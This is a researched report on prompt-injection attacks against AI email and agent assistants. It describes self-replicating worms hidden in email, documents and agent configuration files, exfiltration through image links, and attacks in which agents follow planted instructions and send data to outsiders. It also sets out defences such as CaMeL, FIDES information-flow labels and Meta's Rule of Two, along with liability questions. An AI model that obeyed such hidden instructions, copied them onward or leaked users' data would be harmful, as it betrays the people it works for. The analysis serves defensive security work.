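In their abstract, the researchers call their detector, the Virtual Donkey, robust against unfamiliar worms, but its results vary. They measured the chance that it would rate a random infected draft as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.96 or more on worms with unfamiliar wording, but between 0.79 and 0.97 on a different collection of mail, Hillary Clinton's published emails. The researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could tell the model to reword the instructions in each copy, which would reduce the overlap but might also break the worm. The detector would also miss an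 email that stole data without copying itself.

### Later worms

The closest successor in a mainstream office product spreads through documents. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), published on Måløy's blog En Klype Salt, describes a worm in Copilot for Word. Måløy hid instructions in a document as small white text on a white background. When a user had Copilot write a report from that document, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the new file. Anything drafted from the new file could be infected too, even after someone had deleted the original.

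According to iTnews, Copilot could also find an infected file by itself while searching the user's OneDrive. A stranger might therefore start the worm by emailing the manager an infected price list that she then saves to OneDrive. iTnews doesn't report a test of this.

Måløy reported the worm to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new editing feature stopped his original wording in April, but a reworded version worked. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, which he had bypassed by the next day. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither change fixed the underlying flaw.

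*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without waiting for a person. People run it on their own computers and connect it to chat services. A single message made the agent write a worm into its own configuration file, which it reads at every start, and then send the worm to other agents in its chats. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The worm spread along chains of up to five agents, weakening mainly because the models reworded the instructions as they passed them on. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

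Zha and Wang spread a worm across three open-source agent systems, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. It hid in files that the agents read on a schedule, so it needed no human action after the first message. They also developed wording meant to survive summarising and paraphrasing, but published only general trends for that part. In one of the systems, switching off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left it in the infected agent.

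| Worm | Spreads through | What a person has to do | Tested on | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, revised version | Email drafts | Ask for a draft and send it | The researchers' own mail assistant | 20, with retrieval guaranteed |
| Word worm | Documents | Have Copilot draft from an infected file | Copilot for Word | Not reported |
| AgentWorm | Chat channels | Nothing after the first message | OpenClaw | 5 |
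| Zha and Wang's worm | Slack and Telegram | Nothing after the first message | Three open-source agent systems | 3 |

OpenAI has seen similar behaviour in simulations, where its automated attacker produced prompt injections that simulated agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI observed no effect outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such copying. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), the source for these findings, is a second-hand account of a disclosure from 25 September 2026.

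### Which products could spread a worm by email?

An email worm needs an assistant that stores strangers' mail, draws on it when writing new messages, and either sends those messages itself or has a user who sends them without checking. The worm keeps spreading only if enough recipients have a similar assistant. Cohen and colleagues say that Copilot and Gemini in Workspace can write drafts the way the worm requires, but they tested neither.

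Copilot isn't meant to send mail without a person's approval, so a worm would need people to approve infected drafts. The Outlook flaw let a stranger's email put unwanted material into a Copilot draft, though iTnews doesn't report that the email copied itself. For ChatGPT and Claude, how far an email can reach depends partly on whether the connector is allowed to send mail as well as read it.

Agents like OpenClaw come closest to meeting all the conditions. According to Zhang and colleagues, its default settings let the model use its tools, including those for sending messages, without separate approval. A company creates much the same conditions if it builds an agent to answer routine supplier mail by itself, especially if its suppliers do the same.

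## Which designs limit what an untrusted email can cause?

A company cannot be sure that its assistant will ignore every hostile email, but it can limit what happens when the assistant follows the instructions in one. Filters and training make this less frequent but do not eliminate it. Ahmed and colleagues put three layers of checks around a retrieval chatbot and reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. Other designs try to make one of the attacker's steps impossible, whatever the email contains, but each has a drawback for the user.

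### Keeping outside mail away from the model

An untrusted email can't misdirect a model that never reads it. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps outside mail from Copilot has been in public preview since June 2026, according to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). If the company hasn't registered the sender's domain as its own, Copilot can't summarise the message, refer to it or use it in an answer, as Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* explains. Copilot still answers from SharePoint, OneDrive and internal mail. The rule is off until an administrator creates it, according to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*.

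This would remove much of what the purchasing manager uses the assistant for, because her suppliers are all outside the company. An administrator can choose which employees the rule covers, so the company could apply it to the finance director and leave out the purchasing department. Office 365 IT Pros is most worried about executives, because Copilot can read whatever they can.

The rule is also stricter than preventing theft requires, because the danger comes mainly from questions that bring outside mail and internal files into the context together. A product could exclude outside mail when answering those questions and still summarise an outside thread that the user has opened. Google's controls on Gemini's background searches come closer to this.

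A rule based on the sender's domain has gaps too. If a colleague forwards the stranger's email, the copy comes from an internal address, so Copilot could presumably read it. Copilot could presumably also read an attachment that the manager saves to OneDrive.

In 2025, Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. The new DLP rule would probably have prevented it, because the attack needed Copilot to use an email from outside the organisation. Ferreira's *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* reproduces a Microsoft roadmap entry from April 2025 that listed controls for this risk, with release planned for that June. The entry may describe a different control. Customers got the DLP rule only a year later, and only as a preview. itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* repeats an early Microsoft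 schedule in which the rollout ended in August 2026. By November, Microsoft had moved general availability to June 2027.

### Closing the exits

If the model has to read outside mail, the vendor can try to stop its output from reaching an outsider. The app can refuse to load outside images, remove links to outside addresses, and run code in a sandbox with no network connection. These measures don't depend on how the model behaves. For example, a contract price can't leak through an outside image if the app never requests one.

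Microsoft took this approach after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a theft through a Markdown image. It blocked the technique, looked for variants, and blocked certain untrusted links. EchoLeak and ReLeak still worked, because Microsoft had missed some forms of link and some servers that would pass data on.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests a stricter rule that would not need a list of safe servers. Under this rule, an assistant should open only web addresses that a trusted source returned, and never one that it put together itself. The source has to be trusted because the ZombieAgent attack used ready-made addresses from the attacker's own email. The rule looks like a small inconvenience for users of a mail assistant. The manager would have to open the supplier's email to click on the link to his catalogue.

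### One model reads, another acts

Designers can't remove every means of acting from an assistant that has to send messages or edit a calendar. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a privileged model, which reads only trusted instructions and selects the actions, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text and has no tools that could do harm.

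Debenedetti and colleagues turned this into a working system called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose the manager asks her assistant to send the warehouse the delivery date from the supplier's latest email:

1. The privileged model reads her request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the date, send the date to the warehouse.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
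3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date.
4. The software sends the date to the warehouse.

If the email also contains an instruction to send the contract prices to someone else, the quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it cannot send anything. The program has no step for sending them either, and nobody can add one after the email arrives.

This protects the plan, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that an attacker may still manipulate the data used in a correctly chosen action. If the program took the warehouse's address from the email, for example, the email could supply the attacker's address instead. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. A small policy function checks these records before allowing or refusing each action. Untrusted text can also still affect which of the plan's steps run. If the manager asks her assistant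 to alert the director whenever a supplier reports a delay, a false report will trigger the alert.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases for each model and set-up.

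| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL between agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL reduced task completion more than the earlier summary suggests. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its whole program before seeing any results, so the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format.

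GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so a company might question giving up 13 points to use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues say this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every leading model in a large contest. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on how clever the email is. However, the researchers ran it without data policies, so their results don't show how well it stops an email from supplying a false address.

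The few attacks that got past CaMeL in individual agents all worked the same way. In the researchers' demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put the summary into a message to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent had followed its own rules. The attack on Gemini through calendar invitations exploited a similar handover. The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, at a further average loss of 3.2 points.

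### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose main defence is the labels it attaches to data. Every item gets an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists the people who may read it. When the assistant derives something from several items, the result is untrusted if any of those items is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read the result.

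Suppose the manager asks whether the stranger's offer fits her department's budget. To answer, the assistant needs to read his email and an internal budget that she shares with the finance director.

- Email: untrusted, readers {manager, stranger}
- Budget: trusted, readers {manager, finance director}
- Answer: untrusted, readers {manager, stranger} ∩ {manager, finance director} = {manager}

Before each action, the software applies two rules. An action with consequences must come from a trusted context, and everyone who would receive the information must be permitted to read it. Showing the user an answer doesn't count as an action with consequences.

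| What the model tries to do next | Trusted context? | Recipient may read it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the answer to the manager | Not required | Yes | Allowed |
| Put a budget figure in the address of an image on the stranger's server | No | No | Blocked |
| Email the answer to the stranger | No | No | Blocked |
| Delete a meeting from her calendar | No | Nothing sent | Blocked |
| Email the answer to the finance director | No | No | Blocked, or the manager has to approve it |

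In this example, the result is the same even if the stranger completely controls the model. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the label excludes the finance director because he never received the stranger's email, even though it would be appropriate for him to read the answer.

Labels also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written out of curiosity. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read its draft, so the agent can't send Marco the figures on its own.

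#### Keeping the context clean

If reading one outside email makes the whole conversation untrusted, the assistant can do very little afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text under a name and showing the main model only the name. When the manager asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of three emails, a quarantined model writes the summary and the main model sends it without reading it, so the choice to send depends only on her request.

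Some requests depend on what the email contains, such as "if he asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar". For these, the main model can send the quarantined model a question that allows only yes or no. The answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the assistant act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. An ordinary assistant suffered 152 successful attacks, and FIDES without its policies suffered 21. With the policies on, both suffered none. The difference between them was in how many tasks they completed when nobody was attacking:

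| Tasks completed | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovered more than half of the performance lost to the policies on office tasks, but it did worse than the simpler system on travel tasks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which handled the hidden text better, FIDES's average lead rose from 8 percentage points to 16.

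The zero needs some qualification. The researchers labelled as untrusted every kind of field that at least one attack in the benchmark used, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from. They also excluded several cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful, including attacks that changed the wording of an answer without changing the plan or revealing secrets. The labels restrict only direct transfers of data, so someone who can watch the assistant's actions may still infer a little from them.

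### A false sentence passes every check

Suppose the stranger writes that the current supplier's contract ends in March, when it ends in September, and the model repeats this in its answer. The answer is untrusted and only the manager may read it, so the software shows it to her, as the rules require. CaMeL would also allow this. No data has leaked, but the manager may start negotiating six months early.

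Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem. For example, an email could tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the assistant would pass it on. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires a message's content to be trusted, but this would rule out sending any summaries of outside mail. Microsoft tells developers that they can do without FIDES if the worst case is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action, though a wrong answer may be the worst outcome for someone who signs contracts.

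A product could show the manager the label so that she knew an outsider had influenced the answer. But the label covers the whole answer, including sentences that came from the budget. To mark individual sentences reliably, the assistant would have to summarise each source separately, and the manager would have to compare the summaries herself.

Correct labels don't ensure good decisions either. In one banking test, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious payment. The model classified a payment as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The policies allowed this because the amount and date were trusted data.

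### Asking the user first

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, it can ask the user. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls this check on risky actions the last line of defence. Its main drawback is that it takes up the user's attention. Microsoft now says that relying on human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and takes away the autonomy that makes agents useful. Costa and colleagues call the problem confirmation fatigue.

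Suppose the manager's assistant takes 50 small actions a day and asks her to approve each one. In a month of 20 working days, she would see 1,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless, and she would learn to click "yes". If labels made all but 20 of those requests unnecessary, she would have some reason to read the rest. Microsoft gives this reason for combining labels with approval requests, and adds that a request can show which data came from an untrusted source and who would gain access to it. The version released to developers in May 2026 shows only the blocked action and the label responsible, and Microsoft has asked developers how it could explain more.

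This argument is plausible, but neither Costa and colleagues nor Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on people. Confirmation also doesn't help when the product makes a transfer without asking the user, as with EchoLeak's image request.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a rule in October 2025 for developers who have to choose among these measures. Under it, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

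Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot" that reads, summarises and answers mail. Its developers have three choices. They can let it read only mail from trusted senders. They can run it where there is nothing private to steal. Or they can let it read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's lethal trifecta because the rule's third property includes changing things, such as deleting a meeting. An Email-Bot that is allowed to write freely to trusted recipients could still send the manager's colleagues malicious links. The limit also applies to only one session, which Meta defines as starting with a fresh context, so an assistant with a memory can carry the stranger's instructions from one session to the next. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer and can fail if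 users confirm warnings blindly.

Copilot appears to roughly fit the rule, because it reads outside mail and private files but a person has to approve what it sends. EchoLeak showed that Copilot also had an overlooked way to communicate without that approval.

### What vendors have deployed

In July 2025, Microsoft described further layers of defence behind its filters and Spotlighting: blocking routes by which data could leave, access controls and user approval. It listed label tracking among its research projects. FIDES has since become an experimental feature of Microsoft's software for building agents and of GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Neither announcement says that Microsoft 365 Copilot tracks labels. Developers who use FIDES have to label each source themselves, and it treats any source they forget to label as trusted and public. If they forget to label the function that reads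 mail, FIDES treats a stranger's email as being as reliable as a message from the company.

Administrators of Microsoft's products can adjust several controls:

| Control | Default | Effect on the stranger's email | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLP rule against external email (preview) | Off | Copilot doesn't use it | Forwarded copies and saved attachments |
| Injection filter in Defender for Office 365 | On for customers with Plan 2 | Quarantines it before delivery | Attacks that the filter doesn't recognise |
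| Sensitivity labels and DLP rules for internal items | Company has to set them up | Leaves it less to steal | Anything without a label |
| Excluded domains for web searches | Company has to set them up | None | All email |

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Defender treats a detected prompt injection as high-confidence phishing. Microsoft planned general release for early September 2026. Microsoft's *Domain exclusion for web grounding* (2026) describes a control that lets a company exclude up to 1,000 sites from web grounding. Microsoft says the defence against prompt injection stays on even if a user turns off Copilot Chat's protection against harmful content.

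Google has added confirmation requests to Gemini, and both Google and OpenAI have tightened their handling of links. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) leaves much of the remaining work to the customer. It warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted limits.

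### Does separation defeat the purpose?

People buy these assistants to combine information such as a supplier's message, the contract and last year's prices into a reply that is ready to send. One objection to designs that keep these sources apart is that nobody would want the resulting product. The figures for ordinary assistants give this some support, since adding policies cut the share of office tasks they completed from 75% to 37%. A worker whose assistant fails most of the time will soon paste her mail into another product.

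But most summaries need no outside action. Label tracking lets the manager ask whether an offer fits her budget, read the answer and decide for herself. It is less restrictive here than David C's rule, which would prevent comparing the offer with her budget.

Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks, and their results support the reply for office work. In 95% of the office tasks, the assistant could choose its actions without showing the main model any untrusted text, though half of those tasks needed a quarantined model to read it. FIDES completed only 59%, partly because GPT-4o handled the hidden text poorly, so better models should close some of the gap. These are benchmark tasks, and a real purchasing department may ask for different things.

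The objection is much stronger for agents that act on what they read. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks depended on the content. Many banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants, and FIDES blocked them by design. A company that wants an agent to answer supplier mail without supervision will face the same conflict. It could give that agent only information any supplier may see, such as delivery addresses and order numbers, and keep budgets and rival offers in a system the agent can't open. The agent might still send a supplier a wrong answer, but it couldn't reveal competitors' prices.

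## Who has been harmed, and who bears the risk?

Nobody has publicly named a company that lost data through EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak. How much this should reassure the purchasing manager's company depends on who looked for thefts and what they could see.

### Who says that no customer was affected

A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the EchoLeak flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft did not say how it had checked that no customers were affected. Three days after the flaw became public, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed its exploitation as "none", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). In CISA's scheme, this means that the agency knew of no attacks and no public demonstration code. It doesn't mean that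 anyone had searched customers' mailboxes.

Microsoft's record for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has "No" in the exploitation field. For ReLeak, the published statement comes from Cato, not Microsoft.

Microsoft was in the best position to check whether data had been stolen. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and two of the three ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's servers contacted the attacker's server. If Microsoft kept the addresses that its servers requested, it could search them for stolen data. The manager's company couldn't, because the final request never crossed its network. Its audit log might show that she had asked Copilot a question and which files Copilot had opened, but an innocent question would leave the same entries. To recognise the theft, an investigator would have to find the stranger's email and read its hidden text, and the manager might have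 deleted that email months before.

Copilot's audit log wasn't always complete. On 4 July 2025, a researcher found that Copilot could summarise company files without creating a log entry, in some cases where no link to the file was involved. According to Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass*, Microsoft fixed this but decided not to tell customers, and the researcher warned them that "your audit log is wrong". A company that searched its old logs could therefore have missed a theft that Copilot hadn't recorded.

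A lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were no victims when thefts are hard to notice. If each successful theft had a one-in-ten chance of being noticed, the chance that seven thefts would all go unnoticed would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and Microsoft may be able to detect far more, but outsiders can't make a better estimate without knowing what Microsoft searched.

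### Hidden instructions in criminals' mail

Criminals have begun to put text meant for AI systems into real email. The clearest case comes from Barracuda, a company that sells email security. On 7 October 2026 it described a phishing message aimed at both the recipient and their AI assistant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Opening the password-protected attachment would have led the recipient to malware or a fake login. If the recipient overlooked the message, a hidden instruction could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. The message appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox and had passed a spam check.

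Barracuda also describes an invoice email that would interest a purchasing department. It contained hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a priority action to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who believed the summary would then send the supplier's money to the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine does not report any payment made because of the email.

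Other cases involve AI that filters mail rather than AI that answers a worker's questions. In May 2026, Sublime Security, another email security company, described phishing messages padded with hidden harmless text, including an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel, so that AI filters would classify them as safe. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, a Sublime engineer had seen "a few dozen" distinct cases in a week but said, "We did not see it work." Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* calls the technique indirect prompt injection. The term fits poorly because a romance novel contains no instruction for the filter to follow.

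| Case | AI system it was aimed at | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing with a hidden instruction (Barracuda) | Assistant that summarises mail | None reported |
| Invoice with a fake priority action (Barracuda) | Assistant that summarises mail | None reported |
| Phishing padded with harmless text (Sublime) | Mail filter | The company saw none |
| Gmail phishing with prompt-like text | Tools that security teams use to sort alerts | None reported, and the intent is uncertain |

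The last case comes from TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*. The researcher who found the text thought it strongly resembled prompt injection, but said it might be meaningless filler or a false trail.

Security companies describe a threat that is growing from a small base. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that such attacks get past an assistant's safeguards to compromise inbox data. KnowBe4 and Darktrace both sell email protection, but Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) counts only a handful of attested victims of prompt injection so far, and that count is not limited to email assistants.

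Ordinary phishing is far more common than attacks on AI assistants. Paubox, a company that sells email security to healthcare organisations, cites Microsoft's figure of 8.3 billion phishing emails detected in the first quarter of 2026, or about 640 million a week. Sublime's few dozen cases come from a smaller, separate collection of mail, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a rate. But most criminals evidently still find it worthwhile to deceive people directly.

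Successful attacks may be hard to recognise afterwards. If a manager pays a false invoice because her assistant listed it as urgent, her company will probably record the payment as invoice fraud. An investigator would discover the assistant's role only by asking why she paid and then examining the email's hidden text. Someone who found a way to steal data from Copilot would also have a strong reason to keep it secret.

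### Months in which customers could do nothing

Researchers normally give a vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Microsoft's record for Copilot looks like this:

| Flaw | Researchers told Microsoft | Microsoft fixed it | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | About January 2025 | About five months later, after a first attempt in April | 9.3 |
| ChatMate | February 2026 | April 2026 | 8.8 |
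| ReLeak, through code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |
| ReLeak, through files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Not yet public |
| ReLeak, through images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Not yet public |

Simonovich's team reported all three ReLeak flaws within those 23 days, so the code flaw stayed open for 28 to 50 days after the report and the image flaw for 87 to 109. Infosecurity Magazine calls this a prompt reaction. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the five months for EchoLeak were on the "(very) high side", partly because the flaw was new and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and nearly twelve to fix ZombieAgent, so delays of one to five months aren't unique to Microsoft.

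During those months, companies like the manager's had nothing to install and usually didn't know about the problem. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that when Microsoft announced EchoLeak, it told customers that it had already applied the patch on its servers. Microsoft had a good reason for the secrecy, since announcing the flaw earlier would have helped criminals find it. But it also meant the manager's company couldn't choose to switch Copilot off for its finance director while the flaw was open.

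A few years earlier, customers might never have heard of it. In *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), Microsoft explained that it gave a cloud flaw a public CVE number when customers needed to take a specific action. It changed this policy in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) and began to publish CVE records for critical cloud flaws even if customers had nothing to do. The audit-log fault fell outside the new policy because Microsoft rated it "important", one level below critical, so the rating affects whether the manager's company hears about a flaw.

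Vendors pay researchers who find flaws. Microsoft paid Rubrik's researchers $48,000 for ChatMate, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. Companies exposed in the meantime received no payment, and none is known to have suffered a loss that it could claim for.

### Why one flaw has two scores

The severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Expert Insights reported that the US National Vulnerability Database scored SearchLeak at 7.5, but The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes this and gives the database's score as 6.5, the same as Microsoft's.

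The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) supports Expert Insights' account. Microsoft's judgements came with the record on 4 June 2026, and the database's analysts added their own on 8 June. The analysts' judgements differ only in assuming that the attack needed no action from the victim. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026) also lists 7.5 as the database's score. The database shows Microsoft's score beside its own, which may explain The Next Web's mistake.

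That one judgement accounts for the whole difference. For SearchLeak, the scoring formula adds a number for the damage to a number for how easy the attack is, then rounds up to one decimal place. Both sets of judgements give 3.595 for damage. The ease of attack is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*,

where *u* is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. With the click, the total is 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5. Without it, the total is 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft's judgement fits the attack better, since the victim had to open a link.

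EchoLeak also has two scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3 because it judged that the attack reached beyond the flawed component and could also alter data slightly. The US database's score, which includes neither effect, is 7.5. EchoLeak is therefore much worse than SearchLeak by Microsoft's scores but equal to it by the database's.

Microsoft also rates flaws in words on its own scale, and it rated SearchLeak "critical" despite the medium score. It gave the same rating to another Copilot flaw that scored only 5.3, listed in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026). The two scales are easy to confuse. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported the rating as "10/10 critical" and advised people to patch immediately, although customers could not patch the flaw.

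A company can't use any of these scores as the probability of a theft. CVSS leaves out whether Copilot would retrieve the stranger's email and how often the model would follow its instructions. Another measure, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. GCVE lists an EPSS estimate of 7% for EchoLeak in November 2026, but Microsoft closed the flaw well over a year earlier, so even this figure is of little use for judging the manager's risk.

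### A client's file leaks

Suppose the manager's company uses an outside payroll bureau, and emails the bureau a spreadsheet with the names, salaries and bank details of the company's 400 employees. A clerk at the bureau uses Copilot. A stranger sends the clerk an email with hidden instructions, Copilot reads it alongside the spreadsheet, and some of the data reach the stranger through a flaw that Microsoft hasn't yet fixed. No such attack is publicly known, but researchers have demonstrated something similar to each step.

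Many parties have a stake in the spreadsheet, and they had very different chances of preventing the leak:

- Microsoft could have closed the route for every customer at once.
- The bureau could have kept outside mail away from Copilot, limited what the clerk was able to open, or not bought Copilot.
- The clerk could have declined to use it, but had no reason to suspect the email, which she may never have opened.
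- The manager's company could have asked the bureau about its use of AI before it sent the file.
- The 400 employees could do nothing, and most of them have never heard of the bureau.

In an invented example, the leak costs €200,000, made up of €80,000 for investigators and lawyers and €300 in compensation for each employee. The figures show where the money would come from.

#### What the contracts allow

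Cloud vendors publish "shared responsibility" statements that divide security work between them and their customers. Under Microsoft's version, the vendor of an online application is responsible for the application, servers and network, while the customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access permissions. By that division, Microsoft was responsible for the faulty link filter in the EchoLeak case, and a customer is responsible for a folder it leaves open to all staff.

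However the work is divided, vendors' standard contracts limit what a customer can recover after an attack. Microsoft's standard customer agreement limits its liability for a subscription to what the customer paid for the product in the twelve months before the incident, and excludes lost profits and indirect losses. The limit doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality unless they involve customer data, which is what a hostile email would steal. Google's standard terms for Workspace use the same twelve-month measure. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit, but a payroll bureau with fifty Copilot users probably can't.

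If the bureau pays €30 a month for each of those users, its fees come to 50 × €30 × 12 = €18,000 a year. Even if it proved Microsoft entirely at fault, it could recover no more than that under the contract. The bureau would bear the remaining €182,000, or the manager's company would if the bureau's own contracts cap its liability.

Vendors can choose to accept larger risks. Microsoft promises to defend paying customers against copyright claims over what Copilot writes, provided they used its built-in safeguards, but it makes no comparable promise for cases where an injected instruction causes Copilot to leak data.

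#### What data protection law adds

The spreadsheet contains personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the companies are in Europe. Under the GDPR, the manager's company is the controller of its payroll data because it decides why and how the data is used. The bureau is its processor because it handles the data on the company's behalf, and Microsoft is a further processor that the bureau has brought in.

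Article 28 requires the controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. A processor needs the controller's permission to bring in another, and it remains fully liable to the controller if that other processor fails in its duties. The bureau is therefore liable to the manager's company for Microsoft's failures as well as its own. The bureau's permission to use Microsoft may also be older than Copilot. If its list of processors already included Microsoft because Microsoft hosted its email, adding Copilot might not have changed the list.

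Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Published guidance helps to show what that means for an assistant. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), written for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, advises organisations to do their own risk analysis before they build such models into their work. It also warns that some risk may remain even after an organisation takes every measure listed. After EchoLeak, IPA, a Japanese government agency that promotes information security, concluded that no known method makes the AI itself keep sensitive information strictly apart from other information. It suggests separating AI systems that handle sensitive information from those that don't. This guidance would make it harder for a bureau to defend itself in court if it had connected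 its payroll mailbox to an assistant without any analysis.

In a 2023 case about hackers who broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it also held that the data controller has to prove its measures were appropriate, and that a person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can count as damage.

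Article 82 of the GDPR gives the 400 employees a right to compensation for material and non-material damage. They can claim against the controller for processing that broke the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors, such as those in Article 32, or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, each owes the employee the full amount and can then recover the others' shares. The caps in the contracts don't bind the employees, who never signed them. A company can escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible, and the bureau would have a fair argument if only Microsoft could have known about the route or closed it.

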